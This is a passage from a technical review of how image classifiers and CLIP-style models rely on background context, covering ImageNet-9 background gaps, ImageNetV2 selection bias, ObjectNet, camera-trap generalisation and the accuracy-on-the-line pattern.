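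The result for backgrounds shows that a network can learn more from them than people notice in them without training. This AlexNet had trained on 289,031 pictures with the objects blacked out, a task that people never practise. The result is often taken to mean that networks rely on context more than people do, but it doesn't measure how either uses the background when the object is visible.

### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

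Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built the ImageNet-9 benchmark in *Noise or Signal* to measure how much classifiers rely on the background. It groups ImageNet classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 450 test images each. To separate objects from backgrounds, they used ImageNet's bounding boxes and GrabCut, an algorithm that estimates an object's outline. The table shows the main variants and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 that they trained on ordinary images of the nine classes. Random guessing would score 11.1%.

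| Variant | What the picture shows | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The unedited image | 96.3 |
| Only-BG-B | The background, with the object's box blacked out | 34.0 |
| Only-BG-T | The background, with strips of it copied over the object's box | 43.6 |
| Only-FG | The object on black | 84.1 |
| Mixed-Same | The object on a background from another image of its class | 89.9 |
| Mixed-Rand | The object on a background from a random class | 75.6 |
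| Mixed-Next | The object on a background from the next class in the list | 71.2 |

The ResNet-50 can evidently use the background, since it names the class of a missing object 43.6% of the time. To find out whether it does so when the object is visible, Xiao and colleagues define the background gap:

$$\text{gap}=\mathrm{Acc}(\text{Mixed-Same})-\mathrm{Acc}(\text{Mixed-Rand})$$

This network recognises 89.9% of the 4,050 test objects on a background from their own class and 75.6% on a random one. The gap is 14.3 percentage points, or about 579 fewer objects recognised.

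The 14.3-point drop from Mixed-Same slightly understates the effect of a wrong background, because with nine classes, about one random background in nine comes from the right class by chance. If the network does as well on those images as on Mixed-Same, its accuracy on the other eight-ninths must drop by 14.3 × 9/8, or about 16 points.

Comparing Mixed-Rand with Mixed-Same, rather than with the original images, avoids attributing too much of the loss to the background. Accuracy is 20.7 points lower on Mixed-Rand than on the original images, but 6.4 of those points are already lost on Mixed-Same, where the background still suggests the right class. Rough cutting and the loss of whatever was specific to the original scene probably each account for some of those 6.4 points.

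Xiao and colleagues also estimate that ordinary models need the background to classify about 35% of the images, because the model they examined gets these right in the original but wrong on a random background. This estimate is probably too high, for the same reason. The model, which was trained on a smaller dataset, scores 86.0% on the originals, 73.8% on Mixed-Same and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand, so more than a third of its drop in accuracy occurs even when the background comes from the right class.

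### The most misleading backgrounds

For each object, Xiao and colleagues searched for a background that would make the classifier assign the background's class instead of the object's, and they found one for 87.5% of the objects. The most effective insect background made the classifier classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. When they could choose any insect background for each object, the share rose to 67%.

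A search over many backgrounds can often find one that fools the classifier, even if each background rarely does. If each of 2,000 backgrounds had an independent 0.1% chance of fooling the classifier, at least one would succeed for 86% of objects (1 − 0.999<sup>2000</sup>). Real backgrounds are not independent, and a few insect backgrounds were far more effective than the rest. The 87.5% figure measures how often at least one background fools the classifier, which matters if someone is trying to deceive it. The 14.3-point gap is a better guide to the effect of backgrounds that vary at random.

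A background found this way could also lower accuracy only for the classifier used in the search. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, tested this by pairing each of eight kinds of object from COCO with a different one of eight kinds of background. Li split 40 ImageNet classifiers in half and used one half to find the hardest pairing, which put aeroplanes on buildings, trucks on the sea and cats on grass, for example. On new photographs, 14 classifiers from the other half averaged 50.3% accuracy on random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest one.

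Some backgrounds are hard for classifiers in general, but the effect is concentrated in a few combinations of object and background. When Li left out aeroplanes, trucks, buildings and the sea, the drop shrank from more than 6 points to about 3.

The results for individual combinations of object and background vary even more. Compared with the same objects on plain grey, putting aeroplanes on buildings lowered accuracy by 51 points and putting them on clouds lowered it by 4. No background changed accuracy on dogs by more than about 2 points. A wall full of windows and straight edges may make an aeroplane's outline harder to pick out, so the large drop on buildings is not clear evidence that classifiers rely on sky to recognise aeroplanes. Li also reports that 37% of COCO's aeroplane pictures contain a building, so the combination is not unusual.

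### What cutting and pasting can distort

Pasting an object into a new scene can itself cause errors, as with the elephant that Rosenfeld and colleagues pasted into a living room. The object may have too sharp an edge, keep a rim of its old background, be too large for the scene, or be lit from the wrong side.

Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand use the same cut-out objects, so rough edges lower both scores and their effect mostly cancels in the background gap. Li tested for this effect directly by pasting each object back onto its own photograph, and excluded from the main comparison any classifier whose number of correct answers on 800 such pictures changed by more than 8. Blurring the objects' edges, or trimming a pixel from them, barely changed the loss on the hardest pairing.

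The size of an object is a clue to its class. Xiao and colleagues trained a network only on objects against black, and it still got about 23% of the background-only images right, apparently from the size of the box cut out of each image. A network trained on Mixed-Rand got about 15%. Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand both contain this clue, so it can't explain the gap in accuracy between them.

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) removed the original objects from 260 ImageNet backgrounds and pasted in others at random sizes and positions, producing 953,862 pictures. They ranked the pasted objects' classes by similarity to the original object's class. From the most similar classes to the least similar, accuracy fell by an average of 14.5 points across 35 models. After they adjusted for size, position and the difficulty of each background and cut-out, the fall was still 9.9 points.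 In a separate sample of 30,000 pictures, adjusting for the jump in brightness and colour at the object's edge made almost no difference.

*Lighting* is the hardest to control. Bersch and colleagues slightly varied the brightness and colour of their objects at random, but this doesn't make an object match its new scene. Mixed-Same doesn't solve the problem either, because a fish moved to another underwater picture keeps roughly the right blue tint, while a fish moved to a road doesn't. Some of the background gap could therefore come from mismatched lighting. Bersch and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate visual mismatch from a mismatch in meaning.

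Another result from Xiao and colleagues helps rule out the possibility that random backgrounds simply make objects harder to see. A network trained on the original images scored 73.8% on Mixed-Same and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand, while one trained on Mixed-Rand scored 71.3% and 71.5%. The objects are therefore equally recognisable in both sets to a network that has learned to ignore the background.

### Do more accurate models depend less on the background?

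Xiao and colleagues tested five networks that other researchers had trained on all of ImageNet. The table lists them by ImageNet accuracy. The last column, calculated from the two columns before the gap column, shows how much the number of errors rises when random backgrounds replace backgrounds of the same class.

| ImageNet accuracy | Background only (Only-BG-T) | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap (points) | Rise in errors |
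|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67.9% | 15.7% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 | 45% |
| 77.2% | 11.9% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 | 59% |
| 77.6% | 17.8% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 | 34% |
| 78.5% | 20.7% | 81.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 | 48% |
| 80.0% | 20.6% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 | 53% |

More accurate networks tend to be better at classifying images from the background alone, yet their accuracy falls less when the background is wrong. Xiao and colleagues conclude that better models exploit the background more and are also more robust to changes in it. Both can be true because a model can use the background without being misled by it.

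However, the smaller gap is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. If two models' errors grow by the same proportion, the model that started with fewer errors loses fewer points of accuracy. Measured by the proportional rise in errors, the most accurate of the five networks is no more robust than the least accurate. Fewer errors on random backgrounds still help users, but they may come from better recognition in general rather than less reliance on the background.

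Li's results support the conclusion better. Classifiers with lower ImageNet accuracy lost more on the hardest pairing, with a rank correlation of −0.80 on the new photographs (−1 would mean an exactly reversed order). Average accuracy in this test is near 50%, so a lack of room for errors is a less likely explanation. On the first set of photographs, the weakest held-out classifier's accuracy fell from 33.1% to 23.2%, a loss of nearly a third of its correct answers.

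Training data also seems to matter, but nobody has established how. The five networks in the table have gaps of 6 to 14 points, while five that Xiao and colleagues trained only on images of the nine broad classes have gaps of 13 to 22. When they trained networks on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones, the gap shrank by only 2.3 points, to 13.3, even though narrow classes should make surroundings such as a lawn less useful. Using more images of the same classes hardly reduced the gap.

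### Adding noise to the object or the background

Another way to avoid pasting is to add noise to one part of the original picture. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) collected outlines of the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes. They added random noise to the pixels either inside or outside the outline, at seven strengths. If a model relies mainly on the object, noise on the object should reduce its accuracy more than noise on the background.

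Some models tolerate any kind of noise better than others, so the raw difference would be misleading. Let $a_{fg}$ be a model's accuracy with noise on the object, $a_{bg}$ its accuracy with noise on the background, and $\bar a$ the average of the two. The relative foreground sensitivity is

$$\mathrm{RFS}=\frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

The denominator is the largest difference possible for that average. Suppose a model scores 90% with a noisy background and 70% with a noisy object. Its average is 80%, so the two scores could be at most 40 points apart (100% and 60%), and the RFS is 20/40, or 0.5. A model with scores of 60% and 40% has the same 20-point difference, but its average is 50%, so the scores could be up to 100 points apart and the RFS is 0.2.

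Moayeri and colleagues trained only a final linear classifier for the ten classes and kept the rest of each network fixed. All the models were more than 90% accurate on clean images. ResNets that had undergone adversarial training had the lowest RFS. Adversarial training uses images with tiny changes chosen to cause errors. The result was unexpected because some researchers had linked vulnerability to such changes with reliance on backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues had also found that adversarial training doesn't reduce the background gap.

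Contrastive training, which teaches a network to match two versions of a picture or a picture with its caption, also lowered RFS. In transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between them, RFS rose as the noise got stronger, while in ResNets it stayed about the same. Transformers trained on heavily altered images from ImageNet's 1,000 classes (DeiT) had a much lower RFS than those trained on a larger version of ImageNet (ViT). Moayeri and colleagues suspect that the alterations caused this difference, but the two groups were also trained on different data.

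Reliance on the background depended as much on the class of object as on the type of model. Several models were often more sensitive to noise around ships and birds than to noise on them. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the networks highlighted water and coasts for ships, and twigs and branches for birds. These maps looked similar for models with very different RFS values, so they cannot replace the noise test.

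Noise in the background hides the water around a ship, but it also adds a strong, unfamiliar pattern that could cause errors even in a network that never used the water. RFS therefore measures how easily disturbance in the background spoils an answer, which only partly reflects reliance on the background as a clue. Larger regions also receive more noise in total, but Moayeri and colleagues got almost the same results when they repeated the experiment with the same total amount of noise in both regions.

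### Tests from 2026

Researchers still use ImageNet-9. *DECAF* (You, 2026), for example, audits 72 models by comparing each model's scores for the same object on two backgrounds as both pictures are gradually revealed. Sometimes the background changes the score while the pictures are incomplete but makes little difference once they are complete. Changing how the pictures were revealed increased the models' total reaction by nearly 80%, but the part that agreed with the final difference barely changed. A model's reactions to incomplete pictures are therefore a poor guide to how the background affects its score on a complete one.

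Bersch and colleagues pasted objects onto backgrounds and varied how similar each object's class was to that of the background's original object, rather than using only the same class or a random one. They treated classes as similar if ten ImageNet classifiers used similar weights to recognise them. All 35 models they tested did worse as similarity decreased, losing about 9 to 19 points between the most and least similar classes. CLIP, the only vision-language model among them, showed the same decline.

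The scale comes from classifiers, so it might fit their behavior simply because of how it was built. But the decline also appeared when Bersch and colleagues derived the scale from networks that had first learned without labels, although they used ImageNet labels to read the classes out of these networks. The decline took a different form when they measured distance by WordNet's hierarchy or by the similarity of class names in CLIP. Accuracy evidently depends on how similar the classes look to a classifier rather than how closely related they are in meaning. On some backgrounds, more often indoor or street scenes than natural ones, accuracy rose with distance instead.

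The same study tested objects and backgrounds separately. Removing the natural background lowered the accuracy of six representative models by 12 to 16 points. With the object removed, the six averaged 13.3% on the 1,000 classes, well above AlexNet's 3.8%. Newer networks may be better at using backgrounds, but Bersch and colleagues also filled the object's area with plausible texture instead of black, which probably raised accuracy too.

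They also examined one transformer to see how the background leads to errors. In some of its errors, many individual patches pointed to the right object, but the network's final answer was still wrong. The network had detected the object in these cases but hadn't given it enough weight. The right class was among its top five answers 98.7% of the time. A rule that re-evaluated close decisions raised accuracy by 5.7 points, although they had tuned it on the same images they used to measure the gain.

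These recent studies often test older models. The 35 networks that Bersch and colleagues tested date from about 2016 to 2023, so their results don't show how much models released in 2025 or 2026 rely on the background.

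## How much accuracy is lost when the test images change, and is context to blame?

Pasting an object onto a new background can create unnatural edges and lighting. New photographs avoid this problem, but they usually change many things at once. Classifiers lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, which was built by repeating the process used for ImageNet's test set. They lost 22 points on wildlife pictures from unfamiliar camera locations, and 40 to 45 points on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in random positions. Context could explain part of each loss, but so could viewpoint, object size, wrong labels or harder images.

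### Repeating ImageNet's procedure

The datasets in the 2011 cross-dataset test had different makers and purposes, so a loss of accuracy between them was not very surprising. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) copied ImageNet's original test set as closely as they could. They searched Flickr for photographs uploaded at about the same time as ImageNet's and had Mechanical Turk workers select the ones that showed the target class from grids of 48, as ImageNet's makers had done.

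At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also contained some of ImageNet's own validation images, so Recht and colleagues could estimate how often workers selected those and choose new images with matching frequencies for each class. They removed wrong labels by hand. ImageNetV2 has 10,000 images, ten per class, and every classifier tested did worse on it.

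| Classifier | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 |

Chance can't explain losses of this size, because the margin of error with 10,000 images is at most about one point. Another suspect was overuse of the old test set. For years, researchers had kept whichever settings scored best on the same images, so some of their progress might have been specific to those images. Later models should then have gained less on the new set. In fact they gained slightly more, since the scores of all the models roughly follow

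$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}=1.11\cdot\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}}-20.2$$

with both accuracies in percent. Ten more points on ImageNet go with about 11 more on ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that overuse could still have inflated every model's score by the same amount.

The choice of images mattered much more. Recht and colleagues built two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates, using only pictures that workers had selected more often.

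| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change from ImageNet (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to ImageNet's frequencies (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

Average accuracy differs by 14 points between the hardest and easiest of the three sets, even though all three have the same source and hand-checked labels. Recht and colleagues concluded that classifiers fail on images slightly harder than those in the original test set. They could not say what makes an image harder, but suggested small objects, unusual poses and photographic filters.

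A change of context is unlikely to be the main cause of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2. Its images were selected through the same kind of search and vote as ImageNet's, so boats should appear on water about as often in both. ImageNetV2 is therefore a poor test for context shortcuts, because a classifier that relies on water to recognize boats can still do so.

### How noisy votes made the copy harder

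*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the original ImageNet images and the ImageNetV2 images differed in clarity, even though their selection frequencies in the new vote were almost the same, at 0.71 and 0.73. The frequencies did not reveal the difference because ten votes measure an image's clarity only roughly.

Suppose annotators select a clear picture of a boat 90% of the time and an unclear one 60% of the time. Suppose also that 80% of ImageNet's pictures are clear, because its makers have already filtered them, compared with 20% of the Flickr candidates. A clear picture gets exactly nine votes out of ten with probability 10 × 0.9<sup>9</sup> × 0.1, or 0.387, and an unclear one with probability 10 × 0.6<sup>9</sup> × 0.4, or 0.040. Among the pictures with nine votes, 97% of the ImageNet ones are clear but only 71% of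 the Flickr ones are, because Flickr has so many unclear pictures that a fair number get nine votes by luck. If a large new group of annotators judged these nine-vote pictures, they would select the ImageNet ones 89% of the time and the Flickr ones 81% of the time.

Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simple case in which selection frequencies follow beta distributions, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. If the distribution is Beta(α + 1, β) in ImageNet and Beta(α, β) on Flickr, and *n* annotators judge each picture, the copy has the distribution

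$$p_{\text{copy}}=\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}}+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}$$

With α and β both equal to 2, a copy made with ten annotators is 29% unfiltered Flickr. Forty annotators reduce that share to 9%, and no finite number of annotators reduces it to zero.

To check the real datasets, Engstrom and colleagues collected about 40 new votes per image. Annotators selected ImageNet's images 85.2% of the time and ImageNetV2's 80.7% of the time. Both rates rose, possibly because the annotators were screened more strictly than those used by Recht and colleagues. Screening probably does not explain why ImageNet's rate was higher, since the annotators did not know which dataset an image came from. Consistent with this, the loss of accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points when Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of the original votes per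 image instead of ten.

They then estimated how classifiers would do on ImageNetV2 if its images were really as clear as ImageNet's. The average loss in accuracy fell from 11.7 points to 3.6 ± 1.5. A second method with different assumptions gave a loss of 4.6 points. The slope of the line relating old and new accuracy also fell, from 1.13 to 1.01, so later models seem to gain about as much on new images as on old ones. There is therefore still no sign that overuse of the test set produced false progress.

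Engstrom and colleagues suggest that selection may also explain part of the remaining loss. Annotators approved ImageNet's images twice, once when the dataset was built and again years later, while only the later group approved ImageNetV2's. If the two groups used slightly different criteria, the older images would be easier. However, the correction could hide a small effect of context, because a boat in a dark shed may be harder for annotators to recognize, as it is for a classifier.

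### ObjectNet: household objects in unusual positions

ImageNetV2 preserves the association between objects and their surroundings, which *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) was designed to remove. The researchers paid people to photograph objects in their own homes, with the object, its rotation, its location and the camera viewpoint chosen at random. A teapot was therefore no more likely than a T-shirt to be in the kitchen, and the background gave a classifier no information about the class.

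ObjectNet has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. It has no training set, and its licence forbids using the images to adjust a model. On the shared classes, six networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. These classes are only slightly harder than ImageNet's average, so the choice of classes can't explain the drop.

Barbu and colleagues report that changes in rotation, viewpoint and background each lower accuracy. The drop of 40 to 45 points combines the effects of all three with those of any other differences between photographs taken in people's homes and photographs from Flickr. A chair upside down on a bed, seen from above, would be hard to recognize even for a network that had never used the background.

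Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, also noticed that ImageNet's pictures mostly show a single object close up, while ObjectNet's often show several. A network that names the lamp beside a chair is marked wrong if the label is "chair". Borji drew boxes around the labelled objects in the 18,574 ObjectNet pictures from classes shared with ImageNet, and gave networks only the contents of the boxes.

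Accuracy was then 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported for the whole pictures. When Borji tested both versions with the same code, the difference was 20 to 30 points. This code gave lower scores for the whole pictures, perhaps because it did not combine predictions from several altered copies of each picture. But even adding 30 points to Barbu and colleagues' scores would leave a gap of at least 15 points.

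Cropping removes context but also enlarges the object, so the gain in accuracy doesn't measure the effect of context alone. These networks typically take an input of 224 by 224 pixels. An object that spans a quarter of the picture's width and height covers 56 by 56 pixels, but after cropping it fills the whole input, which is 16 times the area. In one of Borji's tests, cropping raised accuracy on bananas from 27% to 70%. The larger size and the removal of misleading surroundings and competing objects could all have contributed.

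In a smaller experiment, Borji trained separate copies of a network on whole COCO pictures, on crops of the objects' bounding boxes, and on objects cut out along their outlines, then tested each copy on the same kind of picture. Accuracy was 66.9% on whole pictures, 78.0% on boxes and 80.3% on cut-outs. Since the training and test pictures matched, unfamiliar clutter can't explain why accuracy was higher on boxes than on whole pictures. However, the test set had only 300 pictures, so the difference between boxes and cut-outs is about seven pictures.

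Cropping has the opposite effect on ImageNet, where the AlexNet that Zhu and colleagues trained on whole images did worse when shown only the objects. Surroundings therefore seem to help when they suit the object and the object is large, and to hurt when they are random and cluttered. Borji's remaining gap of 15 points compares cropped ObjectNet pictures with whole ImageNet ones, so it would probably shrink if both were cropped.

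*Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), a study of general-purpose image networks, also found a solid improvement with Borji's boxes, so the effect isn't limited to the networks Borji tested.

Some of the remaining gap comes from the pictures and labels. Borji found wrong labels, objects hidden by the hand that held them, and pairs of classes that are hard to separate, such as bath towels and dishrags. Many objects were recognisable only after a careful look. These examples don't show how much of the gap such cases explain. Borji also reports that people reached about 95% in a test by Barbu and colleagues, which suggests that most of the pictures are recognisable. But their task was to name the objects present in a scene, which is easier than finding the one correct label.

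### Wildlife cameras in new places

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) begins with three pictures of cows given to a commercial recognition service. The service was 99% confident that the picture taken in an alpine pasture showed a cow, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for either of the two pictures taken on a beach. To measure the problem properly, the researchers used images from camera traps, which are heat- or motion-triggered cameras that biologists fix in one place. The background at each camera hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the scene.

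Beery and colleagues used 57,868 pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained a network, already pretrained on ImageNet, to recognize 15 kinds of animal from pictures taken on even days at ten locations. They then tested it on pictures taken on odd days at the same locations, and on pictures from nine locations it had never seen. The table gives its accuracy on pictures that contain an animal. The cameras take pictures in short bursts, so the last two rows count a burst as correct if the network was right about any picture in it.

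| What the network received | Known locations (%) | New locations (%) | Loss (points) | Rise in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pictures | 80.9 | 59.0 | 22.0 | 115% |
| The animal's box | 91.9 | 80.4 | 11.4 | 140% |
| Whole pictures, best of each burst | 85.1 | 71.3 | 13.8 | 92% |
| The animal's box, best of each burst | 94.5 | 87.9 | 6.5 | 118% |

Cropping halves the loss in percentage points, which suggests that the background matters. But even with cropping, the number of errors more than doubles at new locations, so the background outside the box can't be the only cause. As with ObjectNet, cropping also makes small animals larger.

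The background could mislead the network because each location has its own mix of species. If one camera photographs mostly opossums and another mostly coyotes, a network can use the rocks in front of a camera to guess the animal, but that clue disappears at a new location. Beery and colleagues found similar proportions of each species in the two test sets, so a change in the overall mix probably doesn't explain the lost accuracy. The network could still have relied on the backgrounds at individual locations, because species could be unevenly spread among cameras even if the totals match.

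The cameras also stand at different heights and distances from the animals, and some use infrared light at night while others use a white flash. Some of the new locations may be harder, with more bushes or more distant animals. Beery and colleagues chose them at random, but nine locations are too few to average out such differences reliably. Wrong labels are a less likely explanation, since biologists sorted the pictures from all 20 locations.

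Training on more pictures from the same cameras barely improved accuracy at new locations. Accuracy on boxes there was 80.6% with a quarter of the training pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Locating the animals was less of a problem than naming them, since detection mAP fell only from about 77 to about 71 at new locations.

If the new cameras are in another part of the world, the images may also show species that were not in the training set. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that accuracy sometimes collapses in a new region because both the background and the species change. Even a classifier that ignored the background would have no label for an unfamiliar species, so these losses don't measure context shortcuts.

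### Old and new accuracy on one line

If classifiers relied on shortcuts to different degrees, two of them could have the same score on an old test set and very different scores on a new one, like the two boat models, only one of which relied on water. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found little of this. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar images against its accuracy on new ones. For many pairs of test sets, the points fell close to a line of the form

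$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}})=u\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}})+v$$

where *u* and *v* are constants for the pair. The function Φ<sup>−1</sup>, called the probit, converts an accuracy into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. It stretches the scale near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain.

A line relating models' accuracy on the original test images to their accuracy on the new ones explained 99.6% of the variation among 219 models on ImageNetV2, and 98.4% among 162 models on satellite images from later years. For animal pictures from new camera traps, it explained 88% among models pretrained on ImageNet but only 54% among those trained from scratch. Earlier work that Miller and colleagues cite also found such a line for ObjectNet. For the pairs of test sets where the line fit best, models stayed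 on it when they had a different architecture, trained for longer or trained on more images of the same kind, even as their accuracy changed.

Recht and colleagues had shown that such a line can arise without any shortcuts. Suppose each image has a difficulty, each model has a skill *s*, and a model is right about an image of difficulty *τ* with probability Φ(*s* − *τ*). If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the model's accuracy is

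$$\mathrm{acc}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

On the probit scale, accuracy rises in a straight line with skill on both test sets, so the two accuracies also form a straight line when plotted against each other. If *σ* is 1 in both sets and the new images are harder by 0.5 on average, a model that scores 60% on the old set scores 46% on the new one, while 80% becomes 69% and 90% becomes 82%. The loss shrinks from 14 points to 8 as the models improve, although they all respond to difficulty in the same way.

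This seems to be evidence against shortcuts as the main cause of the losses. A model that improved only by using the background better should gain on the old test set and fall below the line on a new one with random backgrounds. Miller and colleagues also cite evidence that many methods meant to make models more robust, including adversarial training, fail to raise them above the line on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet.

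But a line shows only that models lose similar amounts, not why. If all the models learned from the same photographs and came to rely on the background to a similar degree, random backgrounds would lower their accuracy by a similar amount on the probit scale, and they would form a line even though a shortcut caused the whole loss. The line for ImageNetV2 is especially weak evidence against a shortcut, since the background is as informative there as in ImageNet. The line for ObjectNet is more relevant, but a shortcut that all the models share could also produce it.

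Miller and colleagues tested whether networks lose accuracy on new images because the images are harder or because the networks learned patterns specific to their training set. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a later set made to replicate it. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 lost accuracy on the later set. Networks trained on ImageNet, and on neither of these sets, lost less but still lost some. Part of the usual loss therefore seems to come from patterns specific to CIFAR-10, and part from images in the later set that are harder for current networks, though people do about equally well on both sets.

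### When the line breaks

Miller and colleagues prove that a line appears in a simplified case with two classes, each a round cloud of points in *d* dimensions. The new test set weakens the difference between the classes by a factor *α*, multiplies the spread *σ* by *γ*, and moves the classes by a distance *β* in a random direction. For any linear classifier that doesn't depend on that direction, with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

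$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}})-\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}})\right|\le\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

In an image with many thousands of dimensions, the right-hand side is small because a random change hardly affects the features a classifier uses. A change aimed at those features can move classifiers off the line. Swapping the backgrounds in the cow example does this because it reverses the ranking of the classifier that relies on the background and the one that relies on the shape.

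Camelyon17, a real dataset of tissue patches that may show breast cancer, does not follow the line. Models with 95% accuracy on patches from familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on patches from a new hospital. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and scores would vary like this if some models relied on those differences more than others, but Miller and colleagues did not confirm this explanation. They also suspected that patches from the same slide or hospital are so similar that the test set contains less independent evidence than its size suggests.

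Added noise can also make models fit the line less closely. For CIFAR-10 pictures with independent random noise on every pixel, the line explained only 44% of the variation between models, compared with 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures. The line was also less regular for camera traps when Miller and colleagues split the pictures into training and test sets differently.

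Models with higher accuracy on familiar images can even have lower accuracy on new ones. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen when the training data are noisy and contain many nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the class. The paper adds that spurious cues can have the same effect by overshadowing the object's more complex features. In such cases, the model with the best benchmark score would be among the worst on new images.

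### Has the gap closed?

The networks that Barbu and colleagues compared improved on both ImageNet and ObjectNet between 2012 and 2018, but the gap between the two scores remained large. Their study and those by Recht, Borji and Miller and their colleagues include no models released after 2021, so they can't establish whether models from 2025 or 2026 have closed the gap on ObjectNet.

A smaller gap would also be hard to interpret. The difficulty model predicts that the loss shrinks as accuracy rises, even if nothing else about the models changes. On ImageNetV2, some loss should remain for any model that, like people, is less accurate on unclear pictures. Pretraining on other images can move models off the line, as it did for camera traps, and CLIP's robustness raises the question of whether pretraining on web data does the same.

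Training sets collected from the web may include the test pictures. Barbu and colleagues put a one-pixel red border around every ObjectNet picture so that anyone could search a training set for copies. Without such a search, a high score from a model trained on billions of web images could partly reflect memorization. Users must remove the border before testing a model.

*WildIng* (2026) tests how well a recognition model handles unfamiliar places, using crops of animals from the wildlife pictures and from pictures of the African savanna. The landscape, the cameras and many of the species differ between the two regions, so a loss of accuracy would be even harder to attribute to context than a loss between two cameras in the same desert.

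## Do vision-language models trained on web data still rely on context?

Vision-language models still rely on context, although CLIP loses less accuracy than ImageNet classifiers do on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. CLIP models are much worse at recognizing animals photographed in unusual places. Models that answer questions about images often miss objects that don't fit the scene and report objects that would fit but aren't there.

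### How CLIP learns

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) on 400 million image-text pairs collected from the Internet, as they describe in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 words and phrases and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each, which limited the share taken up by common subjects.

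CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a text. Training takes *N* pairs at a time and calculates the similarity $s_{ij}$ between every image *i* and every text *j*. It then adjusts both networks to reduce the loss

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

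The first term is small if each image is most similar to its own text, and the second is small if each text is most similar to its own image. The number τ sets how much a small difference in similarity counts. Radford and colleagues used 32,768 image-text pairs at a time, which gives over a billion possible pairings.

To classify a new picture, a user writes a text for each class, such as "a photo of a boat", and CLIP picks the text most similar to the picture. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.28 to the boat text and 0.25 to the shed text. With τ at 0.01, the lowest value that training allows, CLIP gives "boat" a probability of 95%. The method is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples from the benchmark. Radford and colleagues matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million images that network was trained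 on.

A vision-language model's image network can match pictures to text about boats by detecting water, just as an ordinary classifier can use water to predict the label "boat". Pictures of empty lakes, paired with their own text, serve as a negative set, but nobody checks whether the web has enough of them.

### Smaller losses on changed test sets

Radford and colleagues report that zero-shot CLIP models are much more robust than ImageNet classifiers of the same accuracy. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, while CLIP models lose about 6. CLIP is also more robust on ObjectNet.

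To compare models of different accuracy, Fang and colleagues use a measure called effective robustness. It is the distance of a model *f* above the line β that ImageNet classifiers follow:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\bigl(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\bigr)$$

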